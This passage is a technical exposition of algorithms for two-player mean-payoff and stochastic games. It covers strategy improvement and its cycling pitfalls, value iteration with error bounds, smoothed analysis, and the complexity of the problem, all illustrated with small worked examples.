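Suppose Max chooses once between two absorbing states, A and B, which both pay 1 forever, so either choice is optimal. The equations don't determine the biases of A and B, so a program may return biases of 0 for A and 1 for B, and Max switches from A to B. If the program then returns 1 for A and 0 for B, Max switches back, and this can repeat forever.

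For MDPs, Howard's method avoids this by setting the bias to 0 in the lowest-numbered state of each recurrent class. Denardo and Fox proved in 1968 that it then stops. With two players, the recurrent classes also depend on how Min replies, and Min may have several optimal replies with different classes. Cochet-Terrasson and Gaubert proposed a remedy in 2006, and Akian and colleagues worked out the details and proved that it works. It adds two rules to the procedure:

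1. Keep the current action in a state whenever it ties for best. This is conservative switching.
2. If a round leaves the gain unchanged in every state, find the critical states, which are those that recur under some optimal reply of Min to Max's new strategy. Keep the old bias there and recompute it only in the other states.

The second rule gives Min a simpler one-player problem, in which play ends when it reaches a critical state and the final payment is that state's old bias.

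Together, the rules prevent any strategy from coming up twice. If the gain has not changed, then $e$ must be 0 in every critical state, since a positive $e$ there would have raised the gain. By the first rule, Max has therefore not switched in any critical state, and the old bias still fits there. Akian and colleagues show that the set of critical states can then only shrink and the bias can only rise. If a strategy came up a second time, the gain, the critical states and the bias would have stayed the same in every round in between. But then no switch would have been an improvement, so the method would already have stopped.

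Their example of a cycle has five positions, and a coin toss decides at each stage which player picks the next one. The method improves Min's strategy. Two pairs of positions each give a long-run average of 0, and Min can move to either pair from the fifth position. The first computed bias is 1/2 lower at the second pair than at the first, so Min switches to the second. Solving the equations again can make the bias 1/2 higher at the second pair, and Min then switches back. If the method keeps the old bias in the critical states, it stops after the first switch.

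A program must also compare biases whenever gains tie. In the exit example, if Max exits from A, Min's best reply is to return from B, so passing and exiting have equal gains. A program that switched to passing because of this tie would have Max pass forever and receive 0, although exiting scores 3 in the bias equation and passing only −3.

Rounds that leave the gain unchanged are common in practice, as Akian and colleagues found in experiments that included games with a million states and ten million actions. These games took a few hours to solve on a single processor core.

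### One state at a time, and all discount factors at once

Another way to avoid cycles is to run strategy improvement on the discounted game. In place of gain and bias, Max compares the values of

$$(1-\beta)\,r(s,a)+\beta\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)\,v_\beta(t),$$

where $v_\beta$ is the payoff after Min's best reply. Even a switch in a state that the system visits only once now raises the discounted payoff from that state, so no strategy comes up twice. Denardo described this version in 1967. The drawback is that the average payoff may require a $\beta$ so close to 1, particularly in games with random moves, that ordinary floating-point arithmetic is not accurate enough.

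Raghavan and Syed (2003) developed a version of strategy improvement for perfect-information games with a fixed discount factor. A player changes the action in only one state at a time, going through the states in a fixed order and making the first improving change. After the opponent replies, the search restarts from the first state.

The fixed order allows a proof by induction. The method keeps the current action in the last state until no change in the earlier states helps. By then it has solved the smaller game in which the last state has only that action. The value of the full game is the best of the values of these smaller games for the player who moves in the last state. If another action improves on the current one there, the method moves to a smaller game with a better value, so it never returns to an action it has discarded in that state. The number of smaller games can grow exponentially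 with the number of states.

Avrachenkov and colleagues adapt this to the average payoff by keeping $\lambda=1-\beta$ as a variable and using their lowest-order comparison of payoffs for small $\lambda$. In each round, the method solves the opponent's whole MDP using a linear program whose entries are rational functions of $\lambda$.

In the running example, Min's best reply to "stay" is "back" for all small $\lambda$, and the discounted payoffs are 1 in state 1 and $1-\lambda$ in state 2. If Max goes once and then returns to staying, the payoff is

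$$8\lambda+(1-\lambda)^2=1+6\lambda+\lambda^2,$$

which is more than 1, so Max switches. The coefficient 6 is the number $e(1)$ from the calculation with gain and bias. That calculation keeps only the first two coefficients, whereas this one keeps them all, so it finds Blackwell-optimal strategies for both players. The gain-and-bias version may stop earlier, at a pair that is optimal for the average but not for every discount factor near 1.

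The final strategies stay optimal over a range of discount factors, which ends where one of the last round's comparisons changes sign, as at $\beta=1/3$ in the running example. For a five-state game from Raghavan and Syed, Avrachenkov and colleagues find that the final pair is optimal for all discount factors from about 0.745 upwards.

This method is very sensitive to rounding, because a coefficient that should be 0 but is computed as a tiny negative number can reverse a comparison. If the rewards and probabilities are rational, computing with exact fractions avoids the problem.

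### What happens when both players switch

In all these versions, Min finds a complete best reply before Max changes anything. It may seem simpler and fairer to compute the payoff of the current pair and then let both players switch at once. The following game with simultaneous choices shows what can go wrong. Nothing is paid until the payoff becomes fixed for ever:

| | Min's action 1 | Min's action 2 |
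|---|---|---|
| **Max's action 1** | fixed at 12, with probability 1/4 | fixed at 8, with probability 3/4 |
| **Max's action 2** | fixed at 8, with probability 1/4 | fixed at 4, with probability 1/4 |

The value is 8. Max guarantees it by always playing action 1, and Min holds Max to it by always playing action 2.

Suppose that both players start with action 1, which is worth 12 to Max. If continuing is worth 12, the current stage is the first of these matrix games:

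$$\begin{pmatrix}12&9\\11&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}6&7\\5&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The saddle point of the first matrix is the 10, so both players switch to action 2. That pair of actions has a value of only 4 and leads to the second matrix, whose saddle point is the 6, so both players switch back to action 1. The computed payoff therefore alternates between 12 and 4 forever.

Strategy improvement with separate roles avoids this problem here. If Max starts with action 2, Min's best reply is action 2, for a payoff of 4. Based on the second matrix, Max then switches to action 1. Min's best reply is still action 2, the payoff is 8, and neither player has a reason to switch. Max can guarantee the payoff that results from Min's best reply, but cannot guarantee 12.

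Perfect information does not rule out such cycles. Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2024), in *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games*, credit Condon (1993) with showing that symmetric strategy improvement can cycle. They propose a method for deterministic discounted games that treats both players alike and does not cycle. It looks for numbers $v(s)$ that satisfy

$$v(s)\ge r+\beta v(t)\ \text{ in Max's states},\qquad v(s)\le r+\beta v(t)\ \text{ in Min's states}$$

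for every move from $s$ to $t$ with reward $r$ (here without the factor $1-\beta$). For one chosen move per state, a linear program minimises the total gap between the two sides. If the total is 0, the chosen moves are optimal for both players. Otherwise, the method changes the chosen moves to reduce the total further.

In a third method, the players take turns finding a Blackwell-optimal reply to each other's latest strategy. If neither wants to change, the pair of strategies is optimal. Avrachenkov and colleagues found in tests that this took less computation than changing one state at a time, but they could not prove that it always stops. They report that it is easy to find examples where a player's guarantee does not improve from round to round, which rules out the obvious proof. The guarantee can fail to improve because Max's full best reply to one strategy of Min may do badly against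 others.

Raghavan and Syed conjectured that, for any fixed discount factor, a sequence of changes can never lead back to the original payoffs if each change affects one state and is an improvement for the player who makes it. A proof of this would settle the question. Bakshi and Sinha use the turn-taking method for the average payoff and describe it as obviously finite, but they cite only this conjecture, so termination of their algorithm remains unproved. Their three-state example does stop at a correct solution, since its value of 25/9 and biases of 4, −4/9 and 0 satisfy the optimality equations.

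The replies also have to be optimal from every state, not just the starting state. Suppose Max picks L or R, and Min sees the choice and sets the payoff to 1 or 0. If Max picks L, one of Min's best replies is to choose 0 after L and 1 after R. Max then switches to R, Min may reply with 1 after L and 0 after R, and Max switches back to L, so the process can repeat forever. Choosing 0 in both cases would prevent this, and it is Min's only reply that is optimal from every state.

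### How many rounds it takes

Strategy improvement usually needs few rounds, but on some games it needs exponentially many. Friedmann found the first such examples in 2009, for a method that Vöge and Jurdziński had designed for parity games. In a parity game, each state has a whole number, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. Such games can be rewritten as deterministic mean-payoff games. According to Akian and colleagues, Friedmann's examples also give an exponential lower bound for discounted deterministic games under Howard's rule, where Max switches every improvable state to its best action. Fearnley extended the result to MDPs with average payoff, so the method can be slow even with only one player.

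Changing the action in only one state per round does not help in the worst case. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) studies the rule of making only the switch with the largest computed improvement. For every $h\ge2$, it constructs a deterministic mean-payoff game on which the method makes exactly $2^h-1$ switches, though the number of states grows only linearly in $h$. The rewards in these games may be very large.

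Dantzig's rule comes from the simplex method for linear programming, which moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. Changing the action in one state of an MDP is such a move. Maat (2025), in *Connecting Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness*, shows that many versions of strategy improvement for parity and mean-payoff games are also instances of the simplex method, if certain ties do not occur. Both methods are fast on most practical problems but take exponential time on specially built ones.

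There is a good general bound if the discount factor is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that Howard's rule is then strongly polynomial for perfect-information games, with or without random moves. This means that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however large the rewards are. For deterministic games with $n$ states and $m$ moves, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, quote the bound as

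$$\frac{6m}{1-\beta}\,\ln\frac{n}{1-\beta}\quad\text{rounds}.$$

For the average payoff, $\beta$ has to be close to 1 and the bound becomes weak. In a deterministic game with integer rewards of size at most $W$, Zwick and Paterson's choice for rounding, $1-\beta=1/(4n^3W)$, turns the bound into

$$24\,m\,n^3\,W\,\ln(4n^4W),$$

which is polynomial in $W$ but exponential in the number of digits needed to write $W$ down. It is also very loose for small games. Without "wait", the running example has $n=2$, $m=3$ and $W=8$, so the bound is about 28,700 rounds, even though Max has only two strategies. With random moves, $1-\beta$ may have to be exponentially small in the number of states, and the bound is then exponential even if all the rewards are small.

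At least some of the dependence on $\beta$ comes from the algorithm itself rather than the proof. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that Howard's rule can take exponentially many rounds on deterministic MDPs when the discount factor is part of the input.

Randomised rules have better guarantees. For general games, their expected number of rounds is subexponential, roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$, and *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (2026) sharpens the bound for one of these rules. The exponential examples show that particular rules are slow but don't prove that the games themselves are hard. For deterministic mean-payoff games, OpenAI published an algorithm in September 2026 that uses no randomness and runs in quasipolynomial time, which is much less than exponential. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites this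 work and points to an advantage of strategy improvement, which returns optimal strategies together with the values. Finding the strategies from the values alone is as hard as solving the game from scratch.

### Randomly perturbed rewards

Smoothed analysis is one way to explain why strategy improvement is fast in practice. An adversary chooses the worst possible game, with rewards between −1 and 1, and then a small random amount is added to each reward independently. If a method is fast on the perturbed game, then small random changes to the rewards are enough to make the hard cases easy for it. Spielman and Teng introduced this approach to explain the speed of the simplex method.

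Loff and Skomra obtained the first such result for two-player games in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games*. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $1/\phi$ to deterministic games. With high probability, their version of strategy improvement then runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $\phi$. The graph must be ergodic, meaning that every starting state has the same value whatever the rewards are. The running example without "wait" has an ergodic graph, since play always returns to state 1, but the exit example does not, because its two exits lead to different absorbing states.

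On an ergodic graph, one number $c$ and one bias $h$ satisfy the optimality equation. A move from $s$ to $t$ with reward $r$ that the optimal strategies do not use misses the optimum by

$$|\,r+h(t)-h(s)-c\,|.$$

Noise makes it unlikely that any of these gaps is tiny. A move comes into use when its reward reaches a threshold that depends only on the other rewards. If the probability density of each reward is at most $\phi$, the chance that a given reward falls within $\alpha$ of its threshold is at most $2\alpha\phi$. The chance that this happens for at least one of the $m$ moves is therefore at most $2\alpha m\phi$.

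Large gaps mean that a moderate discount factor is enough. Let $\Delta$ be the largest value of $|r-c|$ over all moves, divided by the smallest nonzero gap. Loff and Skomra prove that, if no optimum is tied, the optimal strategies of the discounted game are unique and Blackwell-optimal whenever

$$1-\beta<\frac{1}{6n^2\Delta}.$$

They also show that $\Delta$ is at most polynomial in $m$ and $\phi$ with high probability. The method therefore solves discounted games with increasing $\beta$, and by the bound of Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, each game takes little computation. In the running example without "wait", $c=4$, the biases are 0 and −4, and "stay" falls short of the optimum by 3. This gives $\Delta=4/3$, so any $\beta$ above $31/32$ is enough, whereas the general rounding argument gives a threshold of $255/256$.

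Boros and colleagues claimed a similar theorem in 2011, but their attempt failed in the two-player case and they later retracted the claim. One way to follow their approach is to track how the value changes as a single reward varies. With one player, the graph of the value has at most $n$ break points, but Loff and Skomra note that with two players it can have exponentially many.

Asadi and colleagues removed the condition on the graph in October 2026. When values differ between states, a move can be wrong because it leads to a worse long-run value or has a worse bias. They therefore prove that, after perturbation, the values of any two states are very likely to be either equal or well separated. Their algorithm runs strategy improvement with the discount factors $1-e^{-k}$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, restarting each time. Loff and Skomra independently obtained results for general graphs in 2026.

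Asadi and colleagues also bound the expected running time, which is a stronger result because a method that is fast with probability 99% could still have an exponential average running time if it is slow enough on the other 1%. Running the method again does not help, because the noise is part of the game and does not change between runs. When the required discount factor is too close to 1, their algorithm controls the average by switching to a search whose length is limited by the number of strategies.

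These results do not carry over to games with random moves, at least not for Howard's rule. Christ and Yannakakis constructed MDPs on which the rule needs exponentially many rounds ($2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c>0$), even if every reward is changed by any amount up to one over a polynomial in $n$. Asadi and colleagues take this to exclude an extension to stochastic games. Loff and Skomra take it as a result about Howard's rule only, which fits what Christ and Yannakakis proved, and leave open whether another switching rule could do better.

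## Computing a solution by value iteration

Value iteration solves the game for one stage, then two, then three, and so on, and estimates the long-run value from the results. Each step is one pass through the actions, with no equations to solve, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### Adding one stage at a time

Let $V_N(s)$ be the value of the total reward over $N$ stages from state $s$. Then $V_0=0$ and

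$$V_N(s)=\operatorname*{opt}_{a\in C(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)\,V_{N-1}(t)\Big].$$

This recursion can be written as $V_N=F(V_{N-1})$. The convergence of $V_N/N$ to the value of the endless game follows from Kohlberg's theorem, which gives vectors $v$ and $h$ such that $F(Kv+h)=(K+1)v+h$ for every large $K$. For a fixed large $K$, applying $F$ to $Kv+h$ $N$ times gives $(K+N)v+h$, and applying it to the zero vector $N$ times gives $V_N$. Since $F$ never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two vectors, the two results stay within a fixed distance of each other as $N$ grows, so $V_N(s)-Nv(s)$ is bounded. The error of $V_N(s)/N$ is therefore at most a constant divided by $N$, even if the value differs between states.

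The running example gives these numbers:

| $N$ | $V_N(1)$ | $V_N(2)$ | $V_N(1)/N$ | $V_N(2)/N$ | Increment, state 1 | Increment, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.5 | 4 | 2.88 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 14.75 | 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

With one stage left, Min plays "back". With two left, Max stays, because 1 now and 8 at the end is better than 8 now and 0 at the end. With three or more left, the players choose "go" and "wait".

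After five stages the averages, 3.9 and 2.95, are still far from $10/3$. The last increments, 3.5 and 3.25, are much closer.

### What the increments prove

Any guess at the bias gives bounds on the value. With $V_{N-1}$ as the guess, these bounds are the smallest and largest of the last increments. So after five stages, the value must lie between 3.25 and 3.5. The bounds hold after every stage in every finite perfect-information game, and they never get worse as $N$ grows.

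In the running example, the gap between the two increments halves with each stage from the fourth onwards. After seven stages the increments are 3.375 and 3.3125. The interval between them is short enough that, by the denominator bound, the value must be exactly $10/3$.

The bounds must use the increments of all states. Suppose that Max can earn 1 per stage in the starting state, or pay 100 once to move to a state that earns 2 per stage forever. The value is 2. But for the first 102 stages, the increment in the starting state is exactly 1, because the game is too short for Max to gain by moving. A program that stops when this increment stops changing will return 1. The other state's increment is 2 throughout, so we can conclude only that the value lies between 1 and 2.

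When values differ between states, as in the exit example, the bounds do not meet. The totals from A and B grow by 3 per stage, which is the correct value, but the bounds show only that the value lies between 3 and 5.

### Increments that alternate forever

The bounds may also fail to meet when the value is the same everywhere. An example is a game with two states that lead to each other, with rewards 0 and 2 and no choices. The totals are $(0,2)$, $(2,2)$, $(2,4)$, $(4,4)$ and so on. The two states' increments are 0 and 2 and swap at every stage, so the bounds stay at 0 and 2 although the value is 1. The running example without "wait" has the same problem, with increments that alternate between 1 and 7.

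The standard fix is to make the game stay in its current state with probability 1/2 at each stage and otherwise move as before. The players' choices and Min's payments follow the same rules. For any pair of stationary strategies, this replaces the transition matrix $P$ by $\tfrac12(I+P)$. The equations $\mu P=\mu$ and $\mu\cdot\tfrac12(I+P)=\mu$ have the same solutions, and the probability of ending up in each recurrent class is unchanged. Every pair therefore keeps its long-run average, and the game keeps its value and its optimal pure stationary strategies. In the two-state cycle, the totals become $(0,2)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,4)$, and both increments are 1 from the second stage onwards.

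This repair, also called Krasnoselskii–Mann damping, makes the bounds meet in every perfect-information game whose value is the same in all states. But the general guarantee is weak. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result that reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ may take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ stages.

They obtain a better guarantee from the totals. The smallest and largest entries of $V_N/N$ are also bounds on the value, and periodicity does not stop them from meeting. If the value is a common number $c$ and $h$ is a bias, then

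$$|V_N(s)-Nc|\le \operatorname{sp}(h)\quad\text{for all } s,$$

so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ stages. In practice the increments often do better than their guarantee. In the running example, it takes 75 stages for the bounds from the totals to come as close together as those from the increments do in seven. A program can compute both pairs of bounds at almost no extra cost and use the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.

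### Exact values in deterministic games

Zwick and Paterson (1996), in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, turned value iteration into an exact method for deterministic games. Suppose that the game has $n$ states and $m$ moves, and that the rewards are integers between $-W$ and $W$. Their error bound is

$$|V_N(s)-N\,v(s)|\le 2nW .$$

For the proof, let Max follow an optimal pure stationary strategy and put each move of the play on a stack. Whenever the moves at the top form a cycle, remove them. The average reward on a removed cycle is at least $v(s)$, since otherwise Min could repeat that cycle forever and beat an optimal strategy. After $N$ stages, some number $j\le n$ of moves remain on the stack, with rewards of at least $-W$ each. The total is then at least

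$$(N-j)\,v(s)-jW\ \ge\ N\,v(s)-2nW,$$

because $v(s)\le W$. The same argument for Min gives the upper bound.

With $N=4n^3W$ stages, the error of $V_N(s)/N$ is at most $1/(2n^2)$, so rounding $V_N(s)/N$ gives the exact value. This works even if different states have different values. One stage takes time proportional to $m$, so the total running time is $O(n^3mW)$. This bound is pseudopolynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in $W$ but not in the number of digits of $W$.

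Zwick and Paterson give an example, with one cycle of length $n-1$ and another of length $n$, where the number of stages needed for rounding does grow like $n^3W$. If we only need to know whether the value is above, below or equal to a given integer, $4n^2W$ stages are enough.

### Finding the strategies

The actions that are optimal at the last step of the computation can form a strategy that is far from optimal in the long run. For the running example without "wait", the method of Zwick and Paterson prescribes 256 stages. The totals are then 1,025 and 1,024, and dividing by 256 and rounding gives the correct value of 4 in both states. But with 256 stages left, staying and going are equally good for Max. Staying once earns 3 less than the average of 4, but it shifts the timing of the later rewards so that the last one is 8 instead of 0. A program that breaks the tie in favour of "stay" returns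 a strategy that earns only 1 per stage.

Zwick and Paterson avoid this by testing groups of moves. They choose a state where Max has several moves, delete half of them and recompute the state's value. If the value is unchanged, the deleted moves are unnecessary. If it changes, some optimal strategy uses one of the deleted moves, so they restore those and delete the others. They repeat this until each of Max's states has one move left, then do the same for Min. The repeated computations raise the running time to $O(n^4mW\log(m/n))$.

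Comin and Rizzi (2015), in *An Improved Pseudo-Polynomial Upper Bound for the Value Problem and Optimal Strategy*, find the values and the strategies in time $O(n^2mW)$. They use energy games, in which Max starts with some credit and must keep the running total of credit and rewards nonnegative. Max can guarantee an average of at least $c$ exactly when some finite starting credit is enough in the energy game with $c$ subtracted from every reward.

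A different kind of value iteration, due to Brim and colleagues, computes the smallest sufficient credit $f(s)$ for each state. It starts with $f=0$ and raises the credit wherever it is too low, until

$$f(s)=\operatorname*{opt}\ \max\{0,\ f(t)-r\}$$

holds in every state, where $r$ is the reward of the move from $s$ to $t$. Here opt is the minimum in Max's states and the maximum in Min's, because Max wants to need as little credit as possible. If a credit rises above $n$ times the largest reward in absolute value, no finite credit is enough. For integer rewards this takes time $O(nmW)$.

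In the running example without "wait", subtracting 4 from every reward leaves −3 for "stay", 4 for "go" and −4 for "back". The smallest sufficient credits are 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, so the value is at least 4. In state 1, "go" requires no credit and "stay" requires 3, so "go" is optimal. If we subtract 4.5 instead, every round trip loses 1 and no credit is enough. The value is therefore at least 4 and less than 4.5, and since its denominator is at most 2, it is 4.

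Brim and colleagues searched for the value by binary search, which adds a factor of $\log(nW)$ to the running time. Comin and Rizzi remove this factor by avoiding binary search. For each state, their method finds the number at which the winner of the energy game changes, which is the state's value, and uses the credits found at that number to choose an optimal move.

### Games with random moves

For games with random moves, Allamigeon and colleagues give bounds that depend on the size of the bias and on how close together two different values can be. Let the rewards be integers between $-W$ and $W$, and let $D=nM^{\min(k,n-1)}$ be the denominator bound, with $k$ random states and probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$. If the value is the same in every state, they show that some bias satisfies

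$$\operatorname{sp}(h)\le 8WD .$$

The bounds from the totals are at most $2\operatorname{sp}(h)/N$ apart, so after $16WD^3$ stages they are close enough to leave only one possible fraction. If the value is not 0 and we only want to know who wins, $8WD^2$ stages are enough to make the totals positive in every state or negative in every state. In a deterministic game $D=n$, so this bound is $8n^2W$, which matches Zwick and Paterson's result up to a constant factor.

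Allamigeon and colleagues also recover the strategies without deleting any moves. Let $\kappa$ be the lower bound after $N$ stages, that is, the smallest entry of $V_N/N$, and define

$$x(s)=\max_{0\le i<N}\big(V_i(s)-i\kappa\big).$$

Applying $F$ to $x$ gives at least $F(V_i)-i\kappa=V_{i+1}-i\kappa$ for each $i<N$. Together with $V_N\ge N\kappa$, this gives $F(x)\ge x+\kappa$ in every state. If Max always chooses an action that attains the maximum in $F(x)$, the average payoff is at least $\kappa$. Min's strategy comes from the upper bound in the same way, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Once the bounds are close enough to identify the value, both strategies are optimal, because a strategy's guarantee cannot lie strictly between $\kappa$ and the value.

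In the running example without "wait", two stages are enough to find the right move. The totals are 9 and 8, so $\kappa=4$ and $x=(4,0)$. Going then scores $8+0$ and staying scores $1+4$, so going is better. Proving that the value is 4 takes four stages, when the totals are 17 and 16 and give bounds of 4 and 4.25.

With random moves, the exact totals need more and more digits, because each coin toss can add a binary digit. Allamigeon and colleagues therefore round after each stage, with an error of at most $1/(8D^2)$. The errors add up, but after $N$ stages they shift the average by no more than the error of a single rounding. Their whole procedure, including a second run to construct the strategies, evaluates $F$ at most

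$$128\,W D^3$$

times. For the running example this is 65,536, although the increments identified the value after seven stages.

The bound is polynomial in $W$, and for a fixed number of random states it is also polynomial in $n$ and $M$. If every state has a coin toss, the bound grows exponentially with $n$. Some games are this slow. For example, suppose that crossing a row of 20 states takes 20 consecutive heads, and each tail sends the system back to the start of the row. Crossing takes about 2.1 million stages on average. Now join two such rows in a loop, with a payoff of 1 at every stage in one row and 0 in the other. The long-run average is 1/2 from every state, but from the start of the row with payoff 1, the average over the first million stages is about 0.82.

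If values differ between states, the method of Allamigeon and colleagues finds the states with the highest value. It runs value iteration for the number of steps within which the bounds must meet if all values are equal. If the bounds have not met by then, the states with the smallest total do not have the highest value. The method removes these states, along with every state from which Max cannot be certain to avoid them, and starts again on the rest. This takes at most $n$ rounds and about $65nWD^3$ evaluations of $F$. In the exit example, it would remove B first, then A and the absorbing state with payoff 3, leaving the state with payoff 5. Boros and colleagues had already shown how to use such a procedure, together with a solver for deterministic games, to solve the whole game in pseudopolynomial time when the number of random states is fixed.

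### Using a discount factor instead

Another way to get the value is to solve a discounted game with $\beta$ close to 1 and round the result. Zwick and Paterson show that in a deterministic game the discounted value differs from the long-run value by at most $2n(1-\beta)W$. This is their error bound for $N$ stages with $1-\beta$ in place of $1/N$, so they choose $1-\beta=1/(4n^3W)$ for rounding.

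The discounted game still has to be solved, and value iteration shrinks the error only by a factor of $\beta$ per stage. This takes roughly

$$4n^3W\,\ln(2n^3W)$$

stages, which is more than the undiscounted method needs. For the running example without "wait", a precise count gives about 1,060 stages instead of 256.

With random moves and the same value in every state, the discounted value is within $(1-\beta)\operatorname{sp}(h)$ of the long-run value. By the bound on the bias, rounding then works if

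$$1-\beta\le\frac{1}{16WD^3},$$

which is $1/8192$ for the running example. The condition of Gurvich and Miltersen is about a million times stricter for this game, but it also covers games where the value differs between states, and it gives optimal strategies as well as the value.

### A recursive algorithm for deterministic games

Ohlmann (2026), in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, proposed a method in March 2026 that does not go through the stages one by one. It determines which states have a positive value and which have a negative one, after a small change to the rewards that rules out cycles with a total of 0. It assigns a number $\varphi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward $r$ of a move from $s$ to $t$ by

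$$r+\varphi(t)-\varphi(s).$$

This leaves the total on every cycle unchanged. The aim is to find numbers that make the winner obvious, because from each state one player can keep all future rewards at 0 or on the side of 0 that favours that player.

The algorithm first finds the sets of states where the best immediate reward for the player who moves is negative and where it is positive. If the negative set is no larger than the positive one, the algorithm calls itself on the states it has not yet dealt with to compute how high the running total gets, under optimal play, before play reaches the negative set. These highest totals become $\varphi$, and the algorithm starts again with the new rewards. If the positive set is smaller, it does the same with the players' roles exchanged.

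Suppose we want to know whether the value of the running example without "wait" is greater than 3. Subtracting 3 leaves rewards of −2 for "stay", 5 for "go" and −3 for "back". The negative set is state 2. From state 1, the total reward reaches 5 before play enters state 2, so $\varphi=(5,0)$. The new rewards are −2 for "stay", 0 for "go" and 2 for "back". Max can now choose "go" every time and never receive a negative reward, so the value is greater than 3 from both states.

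Ohlmann proves that the algorithm is correct and that it always stops, but gives no bound on its running time. Each round makes at most about $n$ calls on smaller games and then shrinks the smaller of the two sets, unless it solves part of the game outright. Counting calls this way gives only a bound that grows faster than exponentially. Ohlmann considers the algorithm a candidate for subexponential running time, which no deterministic algorithm had achieved when the paper appeared. The later *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasipolynomial algorithms for these games.

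### When to use value iteration

Value iteration suits very large games in which each action leads to only a few states, the rewards are moderate and the system moves quickly between its states. Each stage makes one pass through the actions and stores only two vectors, whereas each round of strategy improvement solves a whole MDP. Value iteration also suits problems where an approximate value is enough, because the bounds give the maximum error at every stage. Allamigeon and colleagues began their work to explain why value iteration was surprisingly fast on randomly generated games with random moves, so the worst-case bounds are a poor guide to typical running times.

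Strategy improvement is better when rewards are large or play moves slowly between parts of the game. If Max must lose 1,000,000 once to gain 2 per stage instead of 1, value iteration needs more than a million stages before it selects this option. Strategy improvement compares the two long-run averages and switches in the first round. In the game with two rows of coin tosses, it solves 40 linear equations instead of simulating millions of stages. It is also safer when the value may differ between states, because the bounds from value iteration do not meet if it does.

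A few hundred stages of value iteration usually give a good strategy for Max. Strategy improvement can then start from that strategy and compute an exact gain and bias, which can be checked.

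## How much computation the problem requires

A polynomial-time algorithm for perfect-information games with average payoff has existed since November 2026. Its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input length, with all numbers written in binary. For decades before that, every answer was known to have a short proof, but nobody knew how to find one in polynomial time. Papers from before October 2026 therefore make the problem look much harder. In March 2026, for example, Ohlmann still recommended an algorithm because it might turn out to be subexponential.

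### Short proofs for both answers

Complexity theory usually works with yes-or-no questions. Here the question is whether $v(s)\ge c$, given a perfect-information game with rational data, a starting state $s$ and a rational number $c$.

If the answer is yes, an optimal pure stationary strategy for Max proves it. A checker fixes this strategy, solves Min's MDP by linear programming, and confirms that Min cannot push the payoff below $c$. The question is therefore in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the answer is no, an optimal pure stationary strategy for Min proves it in the same way, because Max's best reply earns less than $c$. The question is therefore also in coNP, the class where "no" answers have such proofs. In the running example, "go" proves that the value is at least 3, and "wait" proves that it is less than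 4.

Both halves of the argument depend on pure stationary strategies. Such a strategy has a short description, one action per state, and fixing it leaves the opponent with a finite MDP. A strategy with unlimited memory may have no short description.

If a problem in both NP and coNP were NP-complete, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So these games probably can't be proved hard by showing that they are NP-complete.

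An algorithm that answers the yes-or-no question can also find the value by binary search over $c$. The search needs only polynomially many questions because the value is a fraction whose denominator has polynomially many digits. Deleting actions one group at a time, as Zwick and Paterson do, then gives optimal strategies.

### Proofs that are unique

A game with many optimal strategies has many proofs of the kind just described. The class UP is stricter than NP because it requires every "yes" to have exactly one valid proof. Jurdziński showed in 1998 that parity games and mean-payoff games meet this condition for both "yes" and "no" answers.

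The value vector of a discounted game can serve as the proof, because it is the only solution of Shapley's equation. For a general perfect-information game, the checker can proceed as follows.

1. Compute a discount factor $\beta$ from the input, using the condition of Gurvich and Miltersen.
2. Substitute the proposed vector into Shapley's equation, and reject it if the equation fails in any state.
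3. In each state, take the first action on the list that attains the optimum. By the choice of $\beta$, the resulting strategies are also optimal for the average payoff.
4. Compute the average payoff of this pair from $s$ and compare it with $c$.

Gurvich and Miltersen's $\beta$ is extremely close to 1, but both it and the value vector can be written with polynomially many digits. In the running example, $\beta=0.9$ is large enough. Only $(106/29,\ 92/29)$ passes step 2, step 3 gives "go" and "wait", and step 4 gives $10/3$. The same vector determines the answer for every $c$, whether yes or no, so the problem is in both UP and coUP.

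### How the games reduce to one another

Computer scientists study several kinds of perfect-information game, and an algorithm for one kind often solves another. In this chain, a polynomial algorithm for the games at the head of an arrow gives one for the games at its tail:

$$\text{parity}\to\begin{matrix}\text{deterministic}\\ \text{mean-payoff}\end{matrix}\to\begin{matrix}\text{deterministic}\\ \text{discounted}\end{matrix}\to\begin{matrix}\text{simple}\\ \text{stochastic}\end{matrix}\leftrightarrow\begin{matrix}\text{stochastic}\\ \text{mean-payoff}\end{matrix}$$

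In a parity game, Max wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Replacing each number $k$ by the reward $(-n)^k$, where $n$ is the number of states, turns the game into a mean-payoff game. If $p$ is the highest number on a cycle that visits no state twice, at least one reward on the cycle has size $n^p$. At most $n-1$ rewards have the opposite sign, each of size at most $n^{p-1}$, so they cannot outweigh it. The average reward on the cycle is therefore positive exactly when $p$ is even. For instance, if a cycle in a three-state game has the numbers 3, 2 and 2, the rewards are $-27$, 9 and 9, which total $-9$. When both players use optimal pure stationary strategies, play ends up repeating a cycle that visits no state twice, so Max wins the parity game exactly when the value is positive.

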